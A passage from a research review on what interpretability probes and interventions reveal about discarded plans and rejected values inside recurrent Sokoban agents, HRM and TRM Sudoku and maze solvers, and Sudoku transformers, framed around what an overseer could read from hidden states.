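These conditions are also sufficient but may not be necessary, so a network that fails them could still have such a function. *Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) shows that an LSTM, gates included, can have a related kind of falling function if its weights meet a strict stability condition. But that function measures how far apart two copies of the network are, so if it always falls, copies that start in different states and receive the same inputs end up behaving alike. The Sokoban network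 does not seem to forget its starting state in this way, since different starting states on the same 13-and-7-square level led to different winning routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues do not report testing for an energy function. They describe the effective value of a plan as "the result of an equilibrium", which suggests that competing influences balance out but does not establish that any single quantity decreases in the process.

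Knutson and colleagues checked whether the maze network's hidden state settles. They ran the network for 3,400 passes on 100 mazes of each size and examined the last 400 passes. For each size, the hidden state ended up alternating between two points in 79 to 100 of the mazes. In a few others, it kept moving around two loops. The output pictures were still correct. An energy function for simultaneous updates allows a two-point cycle, but not endless movement around loops. The comparison is only suggestive, because the proof covers simple on-off units and the maze network is more complicated.

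Knutson and colleagues also tested a second network, designed to reach a fixed point. It settled on every maze but solved fewer of the large ones, so settling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) points out that earlier networks of the maze-solving type were not guaranteed to reach a stable state, and proposes a design that is.

Researchers could run a similar test on the Sokoban network by keeping the board fixed, preventing the agent from moving, and recording the hidden state for thousands of ticks. If the state wandered indefinitely or went through long cycles, the network could not have an energy function that falls with every change. If the state settled, the network might or might not have one. The erratic activations on the 40-by-40 level look like wandering, but they came from a network with altered weights.

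A more detailed test might adapt a method from *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026), which splits a trained network's weights into a symmetric part that descends an energy and an asymmetric part that accounts for other movement, such as rotation. This could show how much of the network's behaviour is energy descent. But the method applies to a simpler kind of recurrent network, so researchers would first need a way to handle the Sokoban network's gates.

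### Path activations as a value function

Taufeeque and colleagues prefer a different interpretation. They compare the path activations to a *Q function*, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. If future rewards count in full, the best possible value satisfies

Q(s, a) = r + max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward for action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Information about rewards therefore moves backwards one action at a time. The Sokoban network's extension kernels similarly spread positive activation from targets and negative activation from obstacles.

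This interpretation covers both kinds of pruning. A route blocked by a wall is pruned because its value is low, and a workable route can be pruned because another route has a higher value. Arc consistency accounts only for the blocked route, because it cannot rank two routes that both obey the rules.

For dead ends, the two interpretations are similar. Suppose a value is 1 if the target is reachable and 0 if it is not. The maximum over next actions is then 1 as long as at least one of them has a value of 1, and 0 otherwise. Constraint propagation uses the same test when it checks whether a variable's value still has a support. The Sokoban network only approximates this test, because its kernels add contributions instead of taking their maximum.

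The interpretation fits less well with the rewards used in training. A correct Q function would give longer routes lower values, but the path activations are not lower for longer routes. The network also has a separate output that estimates its future reward, and the researchers think it probably works by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the number of active squares represents a route's length, and the strength of each activation does not need to.

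The winner-takes-all mechanism is also biased. On the level with two equally good routes, the box-down channel broke the tie by reinforcing itself more strongly than the box-right channel did. A true Q function would have given both routes the same value. The activations therefore work like values in that they determine which plan survives, but they are poor estimates of the training reward.

The value interpretation also makes it harder to tell a refuted route from an outcompeted one, since both have low values. Negative activation spreads from walls, but Taufeeque and colleagues note that in the short-term channels it also plays a part in winner-takes-all competition and in rules of thumb that keep boxes out of positions they can never leave. A negative activation at a square could therefore come from a wall further along the path, a stronger competing route, or a learned rule for avoiding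 traps.

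## What remains of a discarded plan in the Sokoban network

An overseer who wants to know what the Sokoban network has ruled out could save its hidden state after every tick or examine only the final state. Saving every tick takes little storage. On a 10-by-10 board, the 96 channels contain 9,600 numbers, so a 120-move game with three ticks per move produces about 3.5 million numbers, or 14 megabytes at four bytes each. An overseer who has the weights and the sequence of boards could also recompute the hidden states later, because the same weights and boards produce the same activations, apart from small rounding differences.

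### What a recording of every tick shows

The table shows what each kind of option should look like, based on the mechanisms that Taufeeque and colleagues found. It includes completed pushes, which also disappear from the plan even though the network has not discarded them.

| Option | Recording of every tick | Final state alone |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | the path rises, the activation at an obstacle turns negative, and the path falls from that end | little activation, or negative activation |
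| Outcompeted | two directions rise at the same square, then one falls while the other grows | little or negative activation beside a strong rival |
| Deferred | a long-term channel is active while the short-term channel stays low | an active long-term channel, if the push is still to come |
| Unrepresented | no rise | little or negative activation |
| Completed | the path rises, then falls as the box or agent moves on | little or negative activation |

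How often an overseer must save the state depends on how long the option lasts. On the 20-by-20 level, the network was already building the doomed path at step 1 and had a valid route only at step 9, so one saved state per move would show the path growing and shrinking. On the level with two equally good routes, both were visible at step 0, tick 1, and the network had settled on one at the box's square by step 1, tick 2. Saving only the last tick of each move would show both routes together once, but it would miss the route in the opening example, which lasted only one tick.

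The final state contains much less information about discarded plans. In the short-term channels, an active direction reduces the activation of the other directions at its square, whether or not they were ever active. The activation for a push the network never considered can therefore end up as negative as the activation for one it nearly chose. A refuted route may leave some negative activation near the obstacle, but the equation for h suggests that this fades once no path arrives there. Taufeeque and colleagues do not report how long it lasts.

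Even in a full recording, a fall in activation does not prove that the network rejected a plan. Bush and colleagues gave their network levels with no agent on the board. It still formed routes from boxes to targets, but in some of these levels it later lost the whole plan and represented nothing in its place. They could not explain why. No box had been pushed, and nothing suggests that an obstacle or a better route was responsible.

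### How the network holds back a deferred push

Seven of the network's 20 box-movement channels are long-term, with at least one for each direction. Taufeeque and colleagues traced how a deferred push reaches the short-term channels when one box has to move right across a square and a box later has to move down from the same square.

A short-term channel for "down" has a gate, j, that admits new content. Until the push to the right takes place, the short-term channel for "right" keeps this gate nearly closed by sending it a large negative input. The long-term "down" channel feeds the short-term "down" channel throughout, but the gate keeps its signal out. Once the first box has moved, the "right" activation disappears, the gate opens, and the push down appears in the short-term "down" channel.

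Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how strongly this gate can act. Suppose the new content, i, and the output gate, o, are both 0.8, and the old cell state contributes nothing. If the total input to the j gate is −4, j is about 0.02 and the channel's output is about 0.01. If the input rises to +1, j is about 0.73 and the output is about 0.42.

A rival direction at the same square thus suppresses both a deferred push and an outcompeted one, so an observer has to check the long-term channels to tell them apart. That check may not always work, because winner-takes-all inhibition does not operate between the long-term channels, and an outcompeted route might also survive there. The activations that Taufeeque and colleagues show for the level with two equally good routes come from short-term channels, so they don't show whether this happens. If the losing route did survive, the final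 state would contain a trace of it, but an observer could easily mistake that trace for a deferred push.

The long-term channels also differ. One long-term channel for "down" fades as other channels take over the push, while the one for "up" stays active alongside them. The pattern also varies between training runs. An automated search found five long-term channels in the original network and two to five in each of four other copies. The search misses some channels that the researchers found by hand, so the copy with only two may have more. If it doesn't, it must hold back some pushes in a different way.

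### What carries a plan from one move to the next

In an LSTM, the cell state would be the natural place to look for remains of an old plan. But averaging out its old contents cost this network only about a fifth of its performance, so Taufeeque and colleagues approximate the network's memory by treating the old cell state's contribution as a constant, μ:

c ≈ μ + i ⊙ j

h ≈ o ⊙ tanh(μ + i ⊙ j)

In this approximation, the network keeps no separate copy of a discarded route once the kernels stop renewing it. The researchers found that the forget gate, which could preserve old contents, is important only in the channels for the agent's next move, where it helps a signal build up.

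These tests measure what the network needs to solve levels, but it may retain more. The cell state could contain faint remains of a dropped route that don't affect play but that a suitable probe could read. Bush and colleagues did probe the cell state, but they trained their probes to find future moves, so a probe for past plans would need different training.

### Abandoned routes in the decoded plans

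Bush and colleagues worked with a separately trained DRC(3,3), which was trained for 250 million steps and solved 97.3 per cent of the standard test levels. They probed it for two concepts. "Box push direction", described in the introduction, is which way the next box will leave a square, or "never". "Agent approach direction" is how the agent will next step onto a square, or "never" if it will not do so again.

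The 3,000 training games provided 106,600 moves, and activations were recorded after the last tick of each move. On new games, the box probe for the second layer had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions. A probe of the same size given only the raw board scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. The agent probes scored somewhat lower than the box probe, at 0.80 to 0.84 in the third layer.

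The researchers then made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The F1 scores for both concepts rose over these ticks in all three layers, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent eventually did. This is consistent with the network building and revising plans, but F1 rises both when the network fills in a missing part of a route and when it removes a wrong one, so the increase doesn't show how much was revision.

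Individual levels show revision more directly. Bush and colleagues present five levels in which the decoded plan first contained a route that could not work and later contained a different one. In one, the plan was to push a box up through a corridor, but the agent could not get below the box. In another, the plan was to push a box down into a corridor, but this would have stopped the agent from reaching the far side of the box for the next push, and from reaching another box and its target.

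The second of these routes fails because a push would shut the agent out, not because a wall blocks the box. The negative activation that Taufeeque and colleagues traced in their network came from a wall. It is still unknown how a network detects that a push would shut the agent out, or whether this produces the same kind of negative activation.

Five further levels give better evidence of why a route disappeared. In each, Bush and colleagues added a wall across a route the network was planning to use after the first move had been made, and the decoded plan changed to a different route over the next few moves. The experimenters added the wall themselves, so the reason for the change doesn't depend on a human interpretation of the level. These are good examples of refuted options, although the decoded arrows show only that the old route disappeared, not what happened in the activations along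 it.

### Why an abandoned route counts as an error

The training labels for these probes record what the agent did later in the game. If the network plans a route and then drops it, each square along that route is labeled "never" or with the direction of the move the agent made there instead. A probe that correctly reads the abandoned route will therefore appear wrong at every square along it.

Abandoned plans must then be among the probe's errors. At the end of a move, 7 to 9 per cent of the box arrows decoded from the second layer, and 13 to 19 per cent of those from the third, did not match what happened later. Bush and colleagues suspect that many of these mistaken arrows are plans the network considered on its way to the final one, because later moves almost always correct them. But a misreading by the probe could also disappear as the activations change. A connected route from a box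 to a target is unlikely to be a misreading, but no label could show whether a single stray arrow is a misreading or part of an abandoned plan.

The label "never" causes a different problem because it doesn't distinguish a square on a rejected route from a square that the network never considered, a wall, or a square that the last box has already left. The scores of the raw-board probe imply that about nine in ten squares have this label, and most of them were probably never part of any plan. When the probe's output at a square changes from "left" to "never", the earlier output is the only sign that the network once had a plan there.

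Path channels preserve slightly more information than the probe's labels. A channel can be close to zero where nothing is happening and clearly negative where something is suppressing a push, whereas the probe could label both squares "never". But a negative value is only limited evidence of a discarded plan, because some of its possible causes do not require an earlier plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues had the same problem when they predicted channel activations from the current board and later moves, because the board and moves cannot account for rejected alternatives. Their method also misses the gradual growth of plans and the difference between short-term and long-term channels. Discarded plans probably account for some of the activity it leaves unexplained, but nobody knows how much.

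### Long-range plans and pacing

Earlier work also did not measure discarded plans. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported that their box probe could predict at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This shows how far ahead the network plans, but it counts only pushes that took place, not planned pushes that never happened. The researchers also left out the first five steps of every game when they collected data for the probes, because the plan was still forming. An overseer would expect to find many of the discarded routes in those steps.

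The agent's walking in circles is concentrated in the same early steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plans were unusually poor when these cycles began. The box probe's F1 score was 51 per cent at that point, compared with 68 per cent at matching times in other games. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points outside them.

Researchers tested whether the network was pacing to gain time by retraining it with an extra action, standing still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. As they reduced that penalty, the network stood still more often, while the total number of steps it spent pacing or standing still stayed about the same. In another test, when the original network was about to walk in a circle, they held it in place and let it compute for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then made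 the same moves it had originally made after the circle, for 30 steps or more. Some circles may be accidental, but most seem only to give the network time to compute.

Pacing early in a level therefore suggests, even to someone without access to the activations, that the network is still working on a poor plan. It doesn't show which routes the network is dropping, and later in a game it can instead mean that the agent has made the level impossible to solve.

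### Writing a rejection into the network

If "never" is part of how the network plans, writing it onto a workable route should make the network avoid that route. The experiment from the introduction, in which Bush and colleagues steered a box onto a longer route, tests this. They ran it on 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. They also ran a matching version on another 200 levels, in which the agent itself could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one.

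A probe has a vector of 32 numbers, w, for each label. To write a label onto a square, the researchers added its vector to the cell state, g, at that square:

g′ = g + w

They wrote "never" onto the short route at every step, but wrote a direction onto the start of the long route only until the agent had stepped there or pushed the box away. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they used random vectors of similar size instead.

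| Layer changed | Agent routes | Agent routes, random vectors | Box routes | Box routes, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with the random vectors varied widely, especially for agent routes, which shows that random interference can push the agent onto the long path. The probe's vectors did far better in every layer for agent routes and in the second and third layers for box routes. The decoded plans changed along with the behaviour, so the network appears to have planned the long route rather than reached it by chance.

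These success rates measure the combined effect of discouraging the short route and encouraging the long one. When Bush and colleagues left out "never" and wrote only the direction, success fell, much more for agent routes than for box routes. They conclude that the network relies more on avoiding "never" squares when planning the agent's walk than when planning a box's route.

The experiment also does not show that the network has a special code for "considered and rejected". The probe learned its "never" vector mainly from squares that were probably not part of any plan. Adding the vector may only erase the signs of a push, so the short route looks like any other unused floor. An overseer could use the vector to steer the network away from a route, but finding the same pattern in a network that had not been altered would not show that the network had rejected anything.

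When researchers edit the network's hidden state to reject a plan, the rejection may also fail to last. Bush and colleagues reapplied their edit at every step. In the 2024 experiments, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the network towards worse plans, and when they stopped, it usually worked out a better plan and followed it. One explanation is that the network keeps rebuilding its plan from the board and has nowhere to store an instruction that a route is forbidden. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that they edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the hidden state still contradicted the change.

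The network can also be made to reject a move by writing the reason against it into the hidden state. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels like the corridor levels in the introduction, where the obvious first push is a mistake. Without extra time to compute before acting, the network failed all of them. The researchers then wrote into the hidden state that the agent would step into the corridor entrance, without changing anything about the box that was about to block it. When they did this in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the box out of the way instead. Writing the correct push for the box into that layer worked no better than adding a random vector.

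Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network checks for conflicts between plans in the second layer or between the second and third. If so, the network drops the bad push because it conflicts with another part of the plan. The trace of the reason is in that other part, and an overseer looking only at the squares where the push disappeared would miss it.

### AI agents studying the same network

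Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI systems could rediscover findings like these. They used Station, a simulated research community in which six agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 choose their own questions, run experiments and read one another's papers. In one task, Du and Chung gave the agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form internal plans. The agents had no web access and did not see the results of Bush and colleagues, which Du and Chung had divided into 11 findings.

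Over three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, or 75.8 per cent. Other automated research systems recovered between 6 and 19 per cent. Station did best at finding representations of future moves, and less well at explaining how plans form or changing them through interventions. It missed that the network plans forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time.

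Stephen Chung is an author of both papers, but the grading seems sound. In another check, one of the Sokoban paper's authors, who did not know which system had written each report, agreed with the automatic grader on 64 of 66 judgements. A bigger uncertainty is whether the AI models, which are newer than the Sokoban paper, were trained on it. If they were, they still failed to reproduce one of its main conclusions.

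One of the 11 findings is that the network revises a plan when the current route is infeasible or inferior. None of the findings covers what remains of the old plan, so the agents could have earned a perfect score without looking for a trace of it.

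## What Sudoku and maze networks reveal about rejected values

The Sokoban experiments had no complete list of the routes open at each moment, so nobody could check a probe for rejected options against a correct answer. In Sudoku, researchers can list every digit still open to a cell. If an empty cell's row contains 1, 2 and 3, its column contains 4 and 5, and its box contains 6 and 7, only 8 and 9 remain. These digits are the cell's *candidate set*, which is its domain after a solver has checked it against the filled cells. A short program can compute this set for every empty cell, so researchers can test exactly whether a network's activations contain it.

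A Sudoku network may also reject a digit in another sense, by writing it into a draft answer and later replacing it. The drafts are easy to read, but they don't show why the network replaced a digit.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a recurrent network with 27 million weights that fills in a whole grid at once and then revises it. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two hidden states, a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H, each with 512 numbers for every cell. With x for the encoded puzzle, the updates are

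z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

The low-level state updates twice, then the high-level state updates once. Two of these cycles make a *segment*, after which an output layer reads a digit for every cell from z_H. The next segment starts from the states that the last one left, for up to 16 segments. Both f_L and f_H are small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Every cell can therefore draw on every other cell directly, whereas information in the Sokoban network has to travel square by square.

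Wang and colleagues trained HRM on 1,000 puzzles and many rearranged copies of them. The puzzles come from a collection called Sudoku-Extreme, on which a good conventional solver has to backtrack 22 times on average. Training compares the output with the finished solution after every segment and adjusts the weights immediately. It normally traces an error back through every step that led to it, but here it stops at the last update of each module. To justify this shortcut, the researchers assumed that the state settles at a fixed point, z* = F(z*, x), where F stands for the whole update. Differentiating with respect to the weights θ gives

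dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ, where (I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J² + …

I is the identity matrix, and J measures how a small change in the state affects the next state. The shortcut keeps only the first term, I.

A small extra output estimates the value of stopping and of continuing. The reward for stopping is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This lets training move on from puzzles the network has already solved.

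### The Tiny Recursive Model

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) questions the fixed-point assumption, because HRM makes only a few updates before training treats its state as settled. z_H was still changing at every step even in Wang and colleagues' supporting example, which used many more updates.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with one two-layer network, f. It also has two states, a current answer y and a working state z:

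z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

The network repeats this round three times per segment, and training backpropagates errors through all of the last round. The halting output predicts whether the current answer is correct. With about 5 million weights, TRM solved 87.4 per cent of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, while HRM solved 55.0 per cent. TRM's score fell to 56.5 per cent when it was trained with HRM's shortcut, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from dropping the shortcut.

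Jolicoeur-Martineau also argues that HRM's high-level state is simply its current solution, since the output layer can turn it into a grid of digits. If so, the network has no obvious place to keep a digit after replacing it.

A later design gives old answers such a place by accident. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, used a single state, s, that averages the network's outputs over time. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update is

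s ← (1 − a)s + a f(s + x)

The rate a ranges from 1 to 1/49 across channels. In the slowest channel, each update multiplies the weight of older outputs by 48/49, so an output from 30 updates ago still has about 54 per cent of the newest output's weight. After all 336 updates, the first output has about a thousandth of that weight. A recently discarded digit must therefore leave a trace, although it is mixed with every other output. Glass and colleagues measured accuracy, which reached 92.1 per cent, but did not test whether a probe could separate one old answer from the mixture.

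### What the draft answers show

Wang and colleagues decoded a draft answer at every step to study how HRM solves puzzles. In Sudoku, they wrote, its strategy "resembles a depth-first search approach", in which the network explores a solution and backtracks at dead ends. In mazes, it "appears to initially explore several potential paths simultaneously" and then eliminate blocked or inefficient ones. They said a definitive account was beyond the scope of their work.

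The evidence for these descriptions is a series of pictures showing digits that break a rule, followed by different digits. A depth-first search would produce such a sequence, but so would a network that rewrites many cells at once until the conflicts disappear. Replaced digits alone don't show that HRM returns to an earlier board after a failed choice, as a depth-first search does.

A blog post from the Poggio Lab at MIT draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the drafts. It describes rule violations that gradually disappear and concludes that HRM "isn't guessing and checking; it's genuinely refining". The drafts fit both descriptions, so they can't show which is right.

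### Long plateaus and false solutions

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) reports that HRM can fail on a puzzle with only one empty cell. When given completed grids with a single row or cell blanked out, HRM held a stable correct answer on only about 75 per cent of them. On some of the others, it found the answer and then changed it, and occasionally it never found the answer. The design doesn't force HRM to preserve the printed digits, so it can overwrite those too.

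HRM failed on a Sudoku with one empty cell, which someone applying the rules would fill immediately. Ren and Liu attribute the failure to training, which used only extremely hard puzzles and gave HRM little practice at keeping a nearly finished grid unchanged. When they added easier copies of the training puzzles, with some of the blanks filled in, the failures disappeared. The one-cell result is strong evidence that the original HRM had not learned a general procedure for applying the rules, but it doesn't show that the architecture can't learn one.

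On hard puzzles, HRM's average error falls smoothly from segment to segment, but individual puzzles look different. The error drops quickly at first, then stays level for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never does. Ren and Liu distinguish four patterns:

- The network finds the solution within a few segments.
- It lingers near a wrong answer, then jumps to the solution.
- It wanders or oscillates without finding anything.
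- It settles on a wrong answer and stays there.

In one puzzle of the lingering type, they found two stable states, one correct and one false. When they started the network close to either, it moved to that state. The false state resembles the local minima of an energy-based network, so they looked for a quantity that might serve as the energy. They counted conflicts:

E = Σ_u Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

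Here u runs over the 27 rows, columns and boxes, d runs over the nine digits, and count(d, u) is the number of times d appears in u. For example, changing one 4 to a 5 in a finished grid puts two 5s in its row, column and box, so E rises from 0 to 3. Between the false state and the correct one, E first rose slightly and then fell to zero, so the false state is a shallow local minimum.

That landscape comes from a two-dimensional slice of a state with thousands of dimensions, and Ren and Liu call it premature to say that HRM minimises E. The resemblance still matters for rejected values because, if HRM jumps from one nearly consistent grid to another, it may replace many digits at once as the whole arrangement changes. There may then be no single rule that explains why it dropped a particular digit.

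### Why Ren and Liu call this guessing

Ren and Liu argue that a reasoner should approach a solution gradually, whereas most of HRM's segments make no visible progress. In their view, HRM accepts the first stable state it reaches, whether or not that state is correct. If so, giving it more varied attempts should help, and they tried three ways of doing this:

- **Data mixing** adds the easier training puzzles described above, which improves each attempt.
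- **Relabelling** swaps the digits throughout a puzzle, for example turning every 3 into a 7, and reverses the swap in the answer. The puzzle is logically the same, but HRM processes it as a new one.
- **Bootstrapping** runs ten versions of the network that they had saved at different points in training.

When a puzzle had several attempts, they took a majority vote among those in which the network signalled that it had finished.

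| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Original HRM | 55.0% |
| Data mixing | 59.9% |
| Bootstrapping | 64.2% |
| Relabelling | 73.2% |
| Data mixing and relabelling | 78.4% |
| Data mixing and bootstrapping | 79.3% |
| Bootstrapping and relabelling | 85.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

The table supports the claim that HRM gets stuck in places that depend on irrelevant details, because relabelling a puzzle doesn't change its logic. It is weaker evidence that HRM guesses. Repeated attempts help any method whose errors vary between attempts, including careful reasoning with occasional mistakes. The vote also relies on the halting signal to discard unfinished attempts, so the improvement comes partly from the network's ability to detect a good answer. A network can also reach this accuracy without repeated attempts. Glass and colleagues' single-state network solved 96.7 per cent of puzzles in one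 run each when they gave it 64 segments instead of 16.

### Rule violations that a probe can read

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) used probes and interventions to study the internals of the released HRM. They found that in Sudoku, z_H holds the draft solution. When they replaced z_H at the last step with the z_H from a different puzzle, cell accuracy fell by 66.7 percentage points and the output shifted towards the other puzzle. The same replacement in z_L lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

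Probes trained to detect whether a cell's current digit repeats another in its row, column or box were right for about 88 per cent of cells at the last step, up from 74 per cent at the first. A probe for whether the digit was correct reached 82.5 per cent. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because HRM solves about half of the puzzles and a solved grid has no violations. A probe that always answered "no violation" would probably do fairly well too.

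To test whether HRM needs the direction that a violation probe had learned, w, Rodrigues and Kang removed it from the state:

z ← z − (z · w)w

Here w has length 1. Removing the direction that the probe found had little effect on Sudoku or mazes, and no more than removing a random direction. The network therefore carries information about broken rules that a probe can read, but doesn't depend on that direction.

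The experiment rules out a simple account in which one readable "violation" signal makes HRM replace a digit. Broken rules could still affect what HRM does. Another probe read the digits from z_H with 98.9 per cent accuracy, and the digits determine which rules are broken, so the network could recompute the violations. It could also store a second copy of them in other directions.

The probes also give little information about why the network rejected a digit. Their directions for row, column and box violations were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. They seem to detect that something is wrong at a cell, but not which rule the digit broke.

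### The comparison of 50 features

A more flexible tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Rodrigues and Kang trained one with 2,048 features. They passed HRM's activations through it, set some features to zero, and let HRM continue with the rebuilt activations.

Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.40. The difference was similarly small on mazes. A version of HRM trained without the gradient shortcut also showed almost no difference, losing 29.64 points of accuracy with the most active features removed and 29.63 with random ones removed. No feature clearly corresponded to a single fact about a cell, such as whether it breaks a box rule or has only one possible digit left. Rodrigues and Kang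 conclude that HRM spreads its computation across the state instead of concentrating it in a few features.

At least some of this may have a simpler explanation. In the Sudoku autoencoder, 704 features were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1 per cent of the time. If the random features came from the full set, about 44 of the 50 would already have been off almost all the time, so setting them to zero should have changed very little. The loss may therefore come mostly from the imperfect reconstruction of the activations, which affects both conditions equally. This explanation also fits the finding that removing 32 features caused a loss of about 12 points in both conditions, far more than removing 50 did. With 16 features, removing the most active ones caused a somewhat larger loss than removing random ones, at 3.08 points compared with 2.13.

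The comparison therefore shows that this method did not find a small set of important features, but it is weak evidence that none exists.

### Whether guessing and refinement conflict

Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as "constraint-aware iterative refinement". They call it refinement because accuracy rises over the segments and later states are better than earlier ones. For example, moving z_H from step 9 back to step 2 of the same puzzle raised cell accuracy by 0.8 points. They call it constraint-aware because the probes can detect constraint violations.

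Their measurements mostly agree with those of Ren and Liu, who found both a smooth average and sudden jumps in the same network. The two are compatible. If ten puzzles each stay at 30 wrong cells until they are suddenly solved, one per segment, the average number of wrong cells falls by three per segment, although no puzzle improves gradually.

The accounts of failure are harder to reconcile. Rodrigues and Kang followed z_H through 93 solved and 107 failed puzzles. The size of each update shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09 in the solved puzzles, while the state kept oscillating in the failed ones. They present this as a measured counterpart to Ren and Liu's false stable states, but a network stuck in a stable state should stop changing. Continued oscillation fits the wandering failures better, so false stable states may be less common than Ren and Liu suggest.

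The term "constraint-aware" also overstates the evidence, since removing the readable violation signal had no special effect. A better test would record the order in which cells reach their final digits. If HRM applies the rules, cells with one candidate should settle first, followed by the cells that depend on them. If it jumps between whole grids, many cells should change together, regardless of their place in the chain of deductions.

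### Why mazes give less evidence of elimination

HRM's maze drafts seemed to show paths being eliminated, but most of any elimination must happen in the first two segments, which leaves little time to observe it. Rodrigues and Kang found that 24.7 per cent of drafts contained a valid path at the first recorded step and 88.7 per cent at the next, after which the figure levelled off near 93 per cent.

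The useful state in mazes also differs from the one in Sudoku. Replacing z_L with the z_L from another maze destroyed 43 to 56 per cent of valid paths from step 4 onwards, while replacing z_H had little effect until the last step. An overseer who learned from Sudoku to watch z_H would miss much of the intermediate route.

Probes could also identify dead ends with more than 96 per cent accuracy, but they could do so at the first step, and dead ends are already present in the input picture. The accuracy therefore doesn't show that HRM used this information to discard anything, or that it fills in dead ends as the maze network in Knutson and colleagues' study seemed to do. When Rodrigues and Kang retrained the dead-end probe from different random seeds, its directions in z_H were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.02, so a probe can evidently be accurate without finding a direction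 that the network uses.

### How far a change spreads

When a solver places a 5, it deletes 5 from the 20 other cells in the same row, column or box and leaves the remaining 60 cells alone. A network that rejected values in this way should show a similar pattern when researchers disturb one cell. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured how disturbances spread in HRM and TRM. They added random noise to one cell's activations and calculated what share of the resulting change stayed nearby:

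L = (change inside the neighbourhood) / (change everywhere)

For Sudoku, the neighbourhood was the cell's own box, which would contain 11.1 per cent of the change if it spread evenly. In the high-level state, the box contained 37.4 per cent of the change for HRM and 19.3 per cent for TRM. Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that high-level updates tend to write information locally, and that repeated updates then spread it further.

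However, the box includes the disturbed cell. In an appendix, the researchers left that cell out and sorted the others by whether they shared a box, a row, a column or nothing with it. The change was then spread almost evenly. HRM's 37.4 per cent is about what one would expect if 30 per cent of the change stayed in the disturbed cell and the rest spread evenly over the grid. The headline figure is therefore poor evidence that influence follows Sudoku's rules.

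Sudoku's rules did show up in a different calculation, the *Jacobian*, which measures how each cell responds to an infinitesimally small change in another. About 25 per cent of HRM's low-level influence was on cells in the same column, compared with 7.5 per cent if it were spread evenly. The connections are therefore sensitive to Sudoku's structure, but the effects of larger disturbances don't follow it. Random noise also doesn't represent a different digit, so replacing the pattern for a 5 with the pattern for a 6 would better test whether the network rules out values in the right cells.

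### Reading candidate sets

None of these HRM studies decoded a cell's full candidate set. The best evidence on candidate sets comes from transformers that solve Sudoku by writing one placement at a time. An early example, *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (Shah, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024), trained a network on the steps of a solver that used seven strategies, five of which only remove candidates. The training data included the digits the solver placed but not the candidates it removed.

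When the trained network was queried about a particular cell, the digits with the highest output scores matched the solver's candidates. The paper's abstract calls this linear probing, but the sets come from the network's ordinary output, not a separate probe. The match suggests that the network learned to account for eliminations it was never shown. It doesn't show where the network stores them, or whether a digit scores low because a rule excludes it.

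Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, came much closer to finding a readable domain. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5 per cent of new ones. They trained probes on its activations from just after it had read the printed digits.

| What the probes read | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
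|---|---|---|
| The digit in each cell | 81 | about 80% |
| Whether a digit is a candidate in a cell | 729 | 100% |
| Whether a digit is already in a row, column or box | 243 | 100% |

A score of 100 per cent for the candidate probes means that they got all nine digits right for every cell. The activations therefore contained complete candidate sets, but in an unexpected form. For a given digit, the probe directions of two cells had a similarity of about 0.33 if the cells shared just one row, column or box, about 0.65 if they shared two, and close to zero if they shared none.

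These numbers would be expected if each cell's direction were the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for its row, column and box. Two cells would then have a similarity of 1/3 if they shared one of these directions and 2/3 if they shared two. So the network probably stores which digits each row, column and box already contains, rather than 81 separate lists, and a cell's candidates follow from adding these up.

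Unlike HRM's violation directions, these proved to matter. Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards on which the network was about to place a digit. For that digit, they changed the activations along the row, column and box directions to their values after the placement:

x′ = x + Σ_S (w_S · x_next − w_S · x)w_S

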